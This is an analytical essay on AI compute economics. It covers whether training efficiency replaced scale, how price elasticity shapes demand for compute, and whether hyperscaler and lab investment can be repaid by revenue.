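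OpenAI therefore turned to efficiency partly by choice and partly by necessity. It found a better use for its compute when it could not easily have scaled up pre-training. xAI made the opposite choice with Grok 4, which cost around $500 million to train and was not clearly better than GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 is the closest thing to a control group here, although xAI was a younger company with different data and staff.

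Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the trend would soon reverse. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million spent on post-training in its example would become $20 million after four months, as much as the pre-training, and $200 million after eight. Post-training would then no longer be a cheap way to improve a model. Epoch AI expected this growth to last little more than another year, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 unless developers ran short of good data or problems to train on.

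### Whether GPT-6 reversed the trend

OpenAI almost certainly returned to large-scale pre-training in 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The return had begun a few months earlier with GPT-5.5, released in April, which OpenAI pre-trained afresh instead of building on an older model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*.

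OpenAI has not published the number of operations, and Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture with Stratechery, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from its Blackwell generation (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026)). Each does about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at a third of their top speed, the assumptions tmychow used for GPT-4, they would have done about 6 × 10^26 operations.

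| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Reported size, text and chips |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's 80% range |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published size and text |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 | Ten times GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgement |
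| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 6 × 10^26 | 100,000 chips for an assumed 90 days |

The same calculation with Epoch AI's highest figures for GPT-4.5, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, gives about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. Astra would still have used more compute unless its run was much shorter than 90 days. You's forecast was that no pre-training run would reach 10^27 operations before 2027. On these assumptions Astra would have needed about 140 days to reach that total, so the published facts are not enough to tell whether he was right.

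The larger run seems to have worked. Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, said Astra's improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was larger than Sol's improvement over earlier models (Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He was referring to tests that OpenAI runs during pre-training, which exclude the effect of later reinforcement learning but not of better data or architecture. Earlier models also played a major part in supervising Astra's training, for the first time at OpenAI. The company credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for the result, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

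The return to larger training runs also made inference more efficient in some cases. tmychow predicted in 2025 that long chains of reasoning would become so expensive to serve that it would be cheaper to use a bigger model, which needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 costs more per token than its predecessor but usually less per task, because it uses fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they illustrate how using more compute in training can reduce the compute needed later.

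### Where efficiency replaced scale and where it moved it

In 2023 and 2024, efficiency replaced scale most clearly in the size of the models that customers used. GPT-4o could do the same tasks as GPT-4 with far fewer parameters, and OpenAI had little reason to go back to serving the older model. With DeepSeek V3, efficiency replaced scale in training, as the model came close to GPT-4o with a fraction of the compute. Both developers were reaching a level of performance that someone had already achieved, as the access effect predicts.

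OpenAI advanced the frontier with o1 and GPT-5 by holding back on pre-training and rapidly increasing the compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at inference. When those became expensive, it went back to larger pre-training runs. GPT-5's final training run is the best example of a better model from less compute, but whether it used less depends on what is counted. Epoch AI asks whether a larger model's compute should also count if that model wrote some of the smaller one's training data.

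Total compute grew throughout. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The leading companies economised on particular models while buying more chips for everything else, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped buying.

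The three episodes are also connected. OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 during the first, DeepSeek followed o1's example in the second, and GPT-5 relied on the methods that had ended the first. The discovery that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason accounts for much of what followed all three. If it had come two years later, GPT-4o might now look like the start of a long stagnation, and GPT-4.5 might have been the best model of 2025. Both those who think efficiency sustains progress and those who think progress needs scale can cite this discovery, because it took little compute but worked on models that had already cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

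A better test would be a leading developer whose total research compute stopped growing for a year or two while it kept trying to improve its best model. DeepSeek comes closest, but it could learn from competitors that were still scaling up, and developers would lose that help in an industry-wide slowdown.

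## Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers demand for compute

Developers bought more chips even as they learned to train and run models with fewer operations. Some people conclude that efficiency itself makes the industry buy more. They usually cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines needed less of it. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 expected efficiency to reduce demand for chips. Whether it raises or lowers demand depends mainly on how strongly buyers respond to cheaper AI.

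### The rebound effect and the Jevons paradox

A more efficient engine uses less coal per job, but because each job is then cheaper, people do more of them. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) distinguishes two outcomes. In a partial rebound, the extra use cancels some of the saving, so coal consumption falls by less than expected. In a backfire, also known as the Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the saving and consumption rises.

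No economic law determines whether cheaper AI will raise or lower demand for compute. In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett notes that in most studies of modern energy markets, the rebound in use after an efficiency gain is too weak to raise total consumption. Cars with better fuel economy have mostly saved fuel, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price. Suppose the price of a unit of AI work, such as a finished task of a given quality, falls tenfold. If e is the same at every price, use is multiplied by 10^e while each unit costs a tenth as much, so spending is multiplied by

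10^e × 10^−1 = 10^(e−1)

If e is 0.7, use rises fivefold and spending halves. If e is 1.3, use rises twentyfold and spending doubles.

If the price fell because each task needs a tenth of the compute, and chips cost the same as before, total compute changes by the same factor as spending. At an elasticity of 0.7, the industry would need half as much compute as before, rather than the tenth it would need if use had not grown. But if a company cuts its price by accepting less profit per task, each task takes as much compute as before, so total compute rises with use even if spending falls.

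The elasticity can also change as the price falls. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, buyers purchase one unit at $1 and 0.3 units more for every 10 cents off. At 67 cents they buy two units and spend $1.33, but at 10 cents they buy 3.7 units and spend only 37 cents. A market like this would follow the Jevons paradox at first, but would stop following it as the price kept falling.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no such saturation point, because more compute keeps improving their answers. Even if that is true, the elasticity need not be greater than one. With an elasticity of 0.7, use grows without limit as the price falls, but spending shrinks.

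### Barnett's argument

Barnett asks whether people will use cheaper AI in place of other things they pay for, above all human labour. If they can do so easily, AI's share of total spending rises as its price falls, which means an elasticity above one. If they mostly use AI alongside those other things, its share falls.

As general computing became cheaper, US spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of GDP. Barnett cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, although computing kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6 per cent by early 2025. Barnett suggests that consumer markets may have become saturated. The trend over the forty years to 2000 was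 therefore a poor guide to the next twenty-five.

He argues that AI will avoid the same pattern only if it keeps opening up new uses, the largest of which would be doing people's jobs. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP. If businesses spent as much on computing as they now spend on wages, computing's share of GDP would rise a hundredfold. This calculation assumes AGI, and even then it may be too high. Businesses would be willing to pay up to the wage for an AI worker, but competition between sellers could push the price down towards the cost of running one.

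This is what Barnett calls the substitution effect. He adds the performance effect, which has some support in how buyers choose models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied weekly use of models on OpenRouter. They estimate that halving a model's price is associated with about 1.6 times the share of use, while an extra standard deviation of capability, roughly what the average model in use gains in a year, is associated with about fifteen times the share. A developer competing for these customers therefore has good reason to turn an efficiency gain into a stronger model. But these estimates measure market share, and customers won from a rival do not raise total demand.

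Spending on AI compute rose a thousandfold while methods improved, which, as Barnett argues, disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) goes further and interprets the joint rise of efficiency and environmental impact as a sign of a rebound effect.

Efficiency and spending on compute could have risen together for other reasons. The success of early chatbots brought in money that paid for both chips and researchers. Some of the causation may also run from spending to efficiency, since larger training runs and more experiments produce much of the measured gain in efficiency. Developers might even have spent more without the gains, because they would have needed more chips to build the same models.

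### How far prices have fallen

The fall in price depends on whether the comparison holds the model, the quality or the price bracket constant.

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | About a thousandfold fall in two years | Demirer and colleagues |
| Price adjusted for quality, 2024–2026 | −71% a year | Zhang and colleagues |
| Average price paid per token, 2024–2026 | −17% a year | Zhang and colleagues |
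| Same models from week to week, weighted by use | +11% a year | Zhang and colleagues |
| List price of economy models, 2020–2026 | −47% a year | Du |
| List price of mid-range models | −36% a year | Du |
| List price of flagship models | No clear trend | Du |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. Models of any given quality were getting much cheaper, but users kept moving to better ones. Zhang and colleagues show that prices at a given quality fall almost entirely because of new models, since sellers rarely change the price of an existing one. When they do, they are as likely to raise it as to lower it. DeepSeek, for example, raised the promotional price of V4 Flash in August 2026.

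*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Among flagships, time explains only 3 per cent of the variation in price. The trends for the cheaper tiers are also weak, explaining 19 and 31 per cent. Du defines the tiers by price, with economy models costing less than 50 cents per million input tokens. A mid-range model whose price drops below that threshold moves into the economy tier, so the mid-range trend excludes any further fall in its price.

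Use has grown far more than falling prices alone can explain. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. The quality-adjusted price fell about 27-fold over the same period. If the price drop had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9. With an elasticity of 0.7, the price drop would account for a tenfold rise. Better models, new applications and OpenRouter's own growth would have to explain the remaining factor of more than 1,300.

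### What the elasticity estimates measure

Estimates of the elasticity for AI range from almost zero to just above one. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The data included each request's model, length, timing and cost, but not its text. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

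This compares different models, so it does not show what happens when one of them gets cheaper. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost about a fiftieth as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had less than a seven-thousandth of the use, presumably because it was much weaker. Strong models tend to be both expensive and popular, which flattens the line even if buyers care a lot about price. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They also see "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox in cheap models that people use for many tasks, but those models could equally be popular because they are good for their price.

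Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 after adjusting for differences in capability. They hoped to use DeepSeek's low-priced releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment, but competitors hardly changed their prices in response, and the same method gave similar estimates for other eight-week periods without a comparable event. The estimate therefore still relies on comparing more expensive models with cheaper ones, and it is too low if the more expensive ones have advantages that benchmarks miss. A seller that actually faced an elasticity of 0.7 could earn more by raising its price, because its revenue would rise and it would serve fewer tokens.

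Demirer and colleagues come closest to a causal estimate. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so comparing hosts holds model quality constant. Using 32,539 daily observations, they found an elasticity of 1.08 between hosts of the same model. After they allowed for lasting differences between hosts, it was 1.11, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.4. Part of this response to price is automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses a customer's host partly by price.

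An elasticity of 1.11 for one host implies a lower figure for the market. If a host cuts its price by 10 per cent and its traffic rises by 11 per cent, the increase may have come entirely from other hosts, leaving total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues therefore take their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, since companies may need a long time to decide what to use AI for.

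Hull and Sattath also collected estimates for rented cloud computing, where demand may behave similarly. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each estimate, as if that estimate held for the whole market and at every price.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different AI models | About 0.06 | 0.11× |
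| Zhang and colleagues | Models, adjusted for capability | About 0.7 | 0.5× |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 1.3× |
| Early Amazon cloud, 2013 | Rented computing | 1.2 | 1.6× |
| Two recent cloud studies | Rented computing | 0.5–0.94 | 0.3–0.9× |

In both the cloud figures and Barnett's history of computing, demand was elastic when the market was young and less elastic later, though the studies used different methods. All the AI figures come from OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate has just under 1 per cent of the inference market. Its customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond more to price than large companies with negotiated contracts do.

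The elasticity of the whole market over several years determines how many chips the industry needs, but nobody has measured it. The available evidence suggests that elasticity is below one in the short run and for existing uses of AI. If so, most of the growth in spending has come from better models and new uses, and cheaper AI would reduce spending on compute if those stopped appearing.

### The price cuts of September 2026

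Several companies cut prices at once in the price war of September 2026. According to Mills, on 22 September OpenAI released versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that cost its top business customers 50 per cent less than the previous ones. On the same day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. For revenue to stay level, use has to double after a 50 per cent price cut and rise by two-thirds after a 40 per cent cut.

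Use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose 172 per cent in a week, well past that mark. But the model had been released that month, and DeepSeek said it beat the company's previous flagship on some benchmarks. Use of a successful new model usually climbs steeply in its first weeks, whatever its price, and some of this growth must have replaced use of other models.

Mills also cites Citadel Securities, which found that lower prices per token were increasing use and that total spending on AI was rising. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported in May that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Spending has clearly been rising for years while prices have fallen, but models were also improving quickly in those months. To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need a price cut that reached the whole market without a better model arriving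 at the same time.

### Why tokens are a poor unit

Most of these studies count tokens, but the number of tokens in a task is not fixed. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent works in a loop in which it reasons, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and corrects itself. Each round takes more tokens. The paper links the spread of agents to the rise in OpenRouter's weekly traffic from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

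Suppose the price per token falls tenfold while developers replace a chatbot with an agent that uses twenty times as many tokens per task. If people do the same number of tasks, token use rises twentyfold and spending doubles, as it would with a demand elasticity of 1.3. Demand for compute rises here because each task uses more tokens, not because cheaper AI leads people to do more tasks. People pay twice as much per task, presumably because the agent does it better.

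Low prices may still have made the agent possible. At GPT-4's original price of $30 per million input tokens, a request of 100,000 tokens would cost $3, and an agent may send many requests for one job. At $1 per million, the same request costs 10 cents. Uses that nobody would have paid for at the old price are part of the long-run response, but they cannot be detected from day-to-day differences between hosts. This is the best reason to think the long-run elasticity is higher than the measured elasticities.

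The amount of compute needed per token also varies between models. DeepSeek V3 needs 74 billion operations per token, while GPT-4 reportedly needs 560 billion. If every user moved from GPT-4 to DeepSeek V3, token traffic could grow more than sevenfold without any increase in compute.

Buyers do not fully control how many tokens they pay for, either. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) notes that the model determines the length of its answer, and shows that even the politeness of the request affects that length. Companies can also divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that one user could pay up to 15 per cent more than another for an identical answer in German. That difference is small compared with the effect of agents, but large enough to matter when an elasticity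 is close to one.

### When chips are scarce

The calculation so far assumes that anyone can buy more compute at the same price. If chipmakers cannot expand production quickly, extra demand raises the price of renting existing chips instead. Efficiency gains then have little effect on how much compute the industry uses, since owners keep their chips busy as long as someone will pay to use them. The gains do change how much work the chips do and how much their owners earn.

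Compute could stay scarce because better models make each chip more valuable. At $2.74 an hour, an Nvidia H100 rents for about $24,000 a year. If a model running on one chip could do the work of an engineer who costs $240,000 a year, an employer could pay several times today's rent and still save money. Rents would rise until supply caught up, and uses worthwhile only at low rents would disappear. Buyers would also have more reason to choose models that need little compute for each task.

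The argument relies on AI work staying valuable as it becomes plentiful. Millions of additional engineers might lower the price of engineering, and open-weight models might do much the same work for less. Rents would also have to rise a great deal to cancel the efficiency gains. If each task needs a tenth of the compute and rents rise by 20 per cent, the cost of a task still falls by 88 per cent.

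Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October 2026. That was about a week after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models cheaper. Barnett would expect chip rents to rise as AI gets cheaper, though slow deliveries of new chips or a large training run could also push up rents.

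The signals have been mixed since then. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a typical advertised rate of $3.53, compared with the $2.74 paid in transactions, so the current price depends on who measures it. In the last week of November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7 per cent while that of the more expensive B300 fell 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A few weeks of falling rental prices would not show that efficiency has reduced demand, because sellers may have ordered more servers than a growing market could absorb.

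## Whether the revenue can repay the investment

Unsold servers and falling rents matter because the owners have spent so much. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, buy most of the chips and build the data centres. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this equipment and sell access to the models they run on it. Customers' payments therefore have to provide a return for both the laboratories' shareholders and the owners of the equipment.

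### What the companies are spending

The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to invest $957 billion of capital in 2026, 106 per cent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and four Chinese companies. TrendForce's earlier forecast for 2026, published in May in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), was $830 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives lower figures of $416 billion for 2025, $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

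Most of this money seems to be for AI. Goldman Sachs expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to invest about $1.7 trillion in AI computing over 2026 and 2027. Other analysts' average forecast for the five companies' total investment in those years is $1.89 trillion, which would put AI's share at about 90 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Goldman's own forecast of total investment is above that average.

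Nor does all of the increase buy more computing power. TrendForce attributes roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to more expensive components.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to its filing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has $750 billion of compute commitments up to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Adding these sums to the cloud companies' spending would count the same equipment twice, because when a laboratory rents a data centre, its rent repays the owner's investment.

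### What the laboratories earn

Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blames mainly compute that it rented under short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts this compute at $5 billion. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

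OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion that year, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 revenue reached $10 billion, about 50 per cent more than in the second. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of $13.5 billion. The smaller figure probably leaves out some costs, since *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the losses OpenAI showed investors as adjusted.

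OpenAI's growth has also stalled, at least for now. Its annualised revenue, meaning current sales projected over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Landymore writes that in September the company had given investors a figure $20 billion higher.

Together the two laboratories took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. Total AI revenue is higher, because Google and Microsoft also sell AI and Meta uses it to sell advertising. But only part of the laboratories' revenue reaches the owners of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter when it took in $17 billion. If that ratio were typical, the owners would receive a little under 60 cents of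 every dollar that customers spend.

### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

Suppose a company spends I on equipment that lasts n years and wants a yearly return of r. If the equipment earns the same amount at the end of each year, that amount has to be

A = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

after electricity, staff and other running costs. For $1 trillion of equipment, a 10 per cent return and a life of five years, A is $264 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, A is $402 billion.

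Goldman assumes that about 70 per cent of the investment goes on chips, servers and networking that last five years, and 30 per cent on land and buildings that last fifteen. The longer life of the land and buildings lowers the amount needed to repay the investment.

However, assuming steady income is optimistic. In their study of cheap and expensive models, Gundlach and colleagues used a rate at which new chips do 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. At that rate, an old chip can compete only if its rent falls by about 29 per cent a year, so the owner has to earn most of the money early in the chip's life.

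| Assumptions for $1 trillion of investment at a 10% return | Yearly income needed after running costs |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years | $264 billion |
| Everything lasts 3 years | $402 billion |
| 70% lasts 5 years, 30% lasts 15 | $224 billion |
| 70% lasts 3 years, 30% lasts 15 | $321 billion |
| Everything lasts 5 years, income falls 29% a year | $436 billion in the first year, $114 billion in the fifth |

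### Why the published estimates differ so much

The consultancy Bain (2025) estimated that AI would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. A year later, the Goldman analyst Ryan Hammond estimated that America's largest AI infrastructure companies would need about $300 billion a year to break even, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). The two estimates measure different things, which is why Hammond's is less than a sixth of Bain's even though he was looking at higher spending, about $800 billion in 2026 against Bain's $500 billion a year.

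Bain assumed that cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue. At that ratio, investing $500 billion a year requires $2 trillion in annual revenue. Bain calculated that revenue would still fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested everything they might save by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

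The news report gives no method for Hammond's $300 billion, but another Goldman calculation points to a likely one. Eric Sheridan's team at the bank worked out what six companies, the five above and SpaceX, must earn between 2028 and 2030 to justify what they invest in AI in 2026 and 2027. 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, describes the steps:

- The six companies invest $1.73 trillion over the two years, or about $863 billion a year.
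- The equipment loses about $276 billion of its value each year.
- A return of 15 per cent takes $129.5 billion a year after tax, or about $164 billion before tax.
- With running costs, the revenue needed comes to between $465 billion and $476 billion a year, or about $1.42 trillion over the three years.

To break even, the companies would need about $920 billion in revenue over three years to cover depreciation and running costs. That is about $307 billion a year, close enough to Hammond's figure that both probably come from the same calculation.

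Goldman applies the 15 per cent return to the average yearly investment, $863 billion, rather than the full $1.73 trillion, so the profit is 7.5 per cent of the money spent. This seems reasonable because equipment loses value as it ages, and the companies would have about half of their money tied up in it on average over its life. The formula for A gives a similar answer. With a 15 per cent return before tax, Goldman's lifetimes and about $34 billion of running costs, the companies need roughly $480 billion a year.

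Most of the gap between Bain's and Goldman's estimates comes from two choices. First, Goldman calculates what one batch of equipment must earn, while Bain assumes that companies keep buying. If they invest $500 billion every year in equipment that lasts five years, they always have five batches in use. At a 10 per cent return, each batch has to earn $132 billion a year, or $660 billion in total. Second, Bain includes cloud companies' other costs, such as research, sales and running data centres, and their other profits, which make up the rest of its $2 trillion.

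Goldman's break-even figure is a minimum. It applies only if the data centres are never replaced and their owners make no profit on them and have few other costs. Bain's figure is for a healthy industry that keeps investing, but the ratio behind it may be too strict for AI, where equipment is a larger share of total costs than in the older cloud business.

Goldman expects another $4.14 trillion of spending between 2028 and 2030 but does not calculate the return on it. If the companies spend that much, the earnings needed for a 10 per cent return on the equipment from both periods will rise to about $1.3 trillion a year, before running costs.

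*$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Bain has also raised its estimate and now expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. At the same ratio, that would take $6 trillion of annual revenue. Bain thinks today's consumer and business markets could be worth up to $1.8 trillion by then, and suggests that the remaining $4.2 trillion would have to come from AI in search, autonomous vehicles, robots and new products such as medicines. By the batch calculation, spending $1.5 trillion a year on equipment requires about $2 trillion of revenue, so today's markets could nearly pay for the equipment but not for the electricity and staff.

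### Whether the money is already on order

Goldman's main evidence that the companies can reach its revenue target is their backlog, meaning contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of about $1.69 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, up 152 per cent in a year. These three need about $1 trillion of the target revenue, equal to 59 per cent of their backlog. Microsoft needs the equivalent of 40 per cent of its own backlog, Amazon 68 per cent and Alphabet 78 per cent.

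Much of the backlog comes from a few AI laboratories, which can pay only if investors keep funding them, as 赵 points out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments total about $1.65 trillion, nearly as much as the whole backlog, though some of that will go to other suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend about 13 times its current yearly revenue, and OpenAI about 15 times. A contract with such a customer is better evidence of how much the customer hopes to sell than of whether it will pay.

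Current rents give a more independent reason for optimism. A data centre has to earn about $11.6 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity to meet Goldman's target. Morgan Stanley assumes that owners who rent out chips earn about $22.9 billion per gigawatt, so rents could fall by almost half and still meet the target. But if rents fell by 29 per cent a year, they would drop that far in two years.

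### How long the chips stay valuable

The revenue needed depends heavily on the useful life of the chips. If it were three years instead of five, Goldman's figure for yearly depreciation would rise from $276 billion to about $438 billion, and the revenue needed for a 15 per cent return would rise from about $470 billion to more than $630 billion. Sceptics think three years is realistic because Nvidia brings out a new generation every year. A chip can stop earning enough to cover its electricity and space long before it stops working.

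Amazon told investors that its servers and network equipment recover their cost in about three years and last five or six, according to 张 in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. If Amazon is right, the last two or three years are nearly all profit, and its buildings, which it expects to last more than thirty years, can house five or six generations of servers. Sceptics think the equipment will have a shorter life, in which case Amazon will only just get its money back.

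Goldman thinks returns are low now because the companies pay for data centres years before they earn from them, but is almost certain that the equipment they already own returns more than 15 per cent. That may well be so, since the companies bought much of it when demand exceeded supply. However, that return is a poor guide to what equipment bought in 2027 will earn, because several times as much will be competing for customers by then.

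Efficiency makes this harder to predict. A better method lets an old chip do more work, which can extend its useful life. But it also lets every other chip do more work, and rents fall if customers don't want that much more work done. The short-run estimates of the elasticity of demand are mostly below one, which suggests that an owner should worry about falling rents.

### The case for betting on AGI

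Unlike these calculations, Barnett's wage-share argument assumes AGI, and it leads to far larger sums. If the 60 per cent of GDP that now goes to wages went to compute instead, spending on compute would be $18 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. With that much at stake, even risking the loss of a trillion dollars might be reasonable.

The return also depends on how likely AGI is, how much of its value investors would keep, for how long, and how much their money improves the odds of achieving it. The table shows calculations for some possible values. In every row, AI does work that accounts for half of the wage bill, or $9 trillion a year, starting in five years, and investors discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. The other values are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

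| Share kept as profit | Years it lasts | Added chance of success | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 percentage points | $1.7 trillion |
| 10% | 10 | 10 points | $343 billion |
| 10% | 2 | 10 points | $97 billion |
| 10% | 2 | 2 points | $19 billion |

All four rows describe the same technology with the same effect on the economy. The amount in the first row would justify all the investment that Goldman expects in 2026 and 2027, even if that investment earned nothing else, but the amount in the last row would not cover half a year of OpenAI's losses.

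If several companies could sell AI workers, competition would pass most of the gain on to the businesses that used them and to those businesses' customers. There are already signs of this. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though higher use more than made up for it. If compute stayed scarce, more of the gain would go to chip owners and chipmakers. Barnett's argument is about spending on compute, so it supports investing in data centres more directly than investing in a laboratory.

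*How long a lead lasts.* Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months. A leader can still earn money if it keeps improving its models, because customers who want the best model have to keep paying for it. But the leader then has to pay for repeated training runs, which reduces its profit. An estimate of two years may be too pessimistic if AI speeds up its own development and the leader widens its lead. For a lead to last ten years, the leader would need something that rivals cannot copy, such as control of the chip supply.

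AGI may be nearly as likely without any one company's investment, because its rivals will go on trying. The company's money then mostly affects who gets there first. This can be a good reason for each company to invest even when all of them together are spending too much.

For investors as a whole, the answer depends on whether AGI requires more compute or a new idea. If it requires more compute, another trillion dollars could help a great deal. Sutskever believes the missing piece is an idea that researchers could test on modest hardware, in which case more data centres would add little to the chance of finding it. The money may also make AGI arrive sooner without making it more likely. At a 10 per cent discount rate, getting the same profits a year earlier raises their present value by a tenth, or about $34 billion in the second row of the table.

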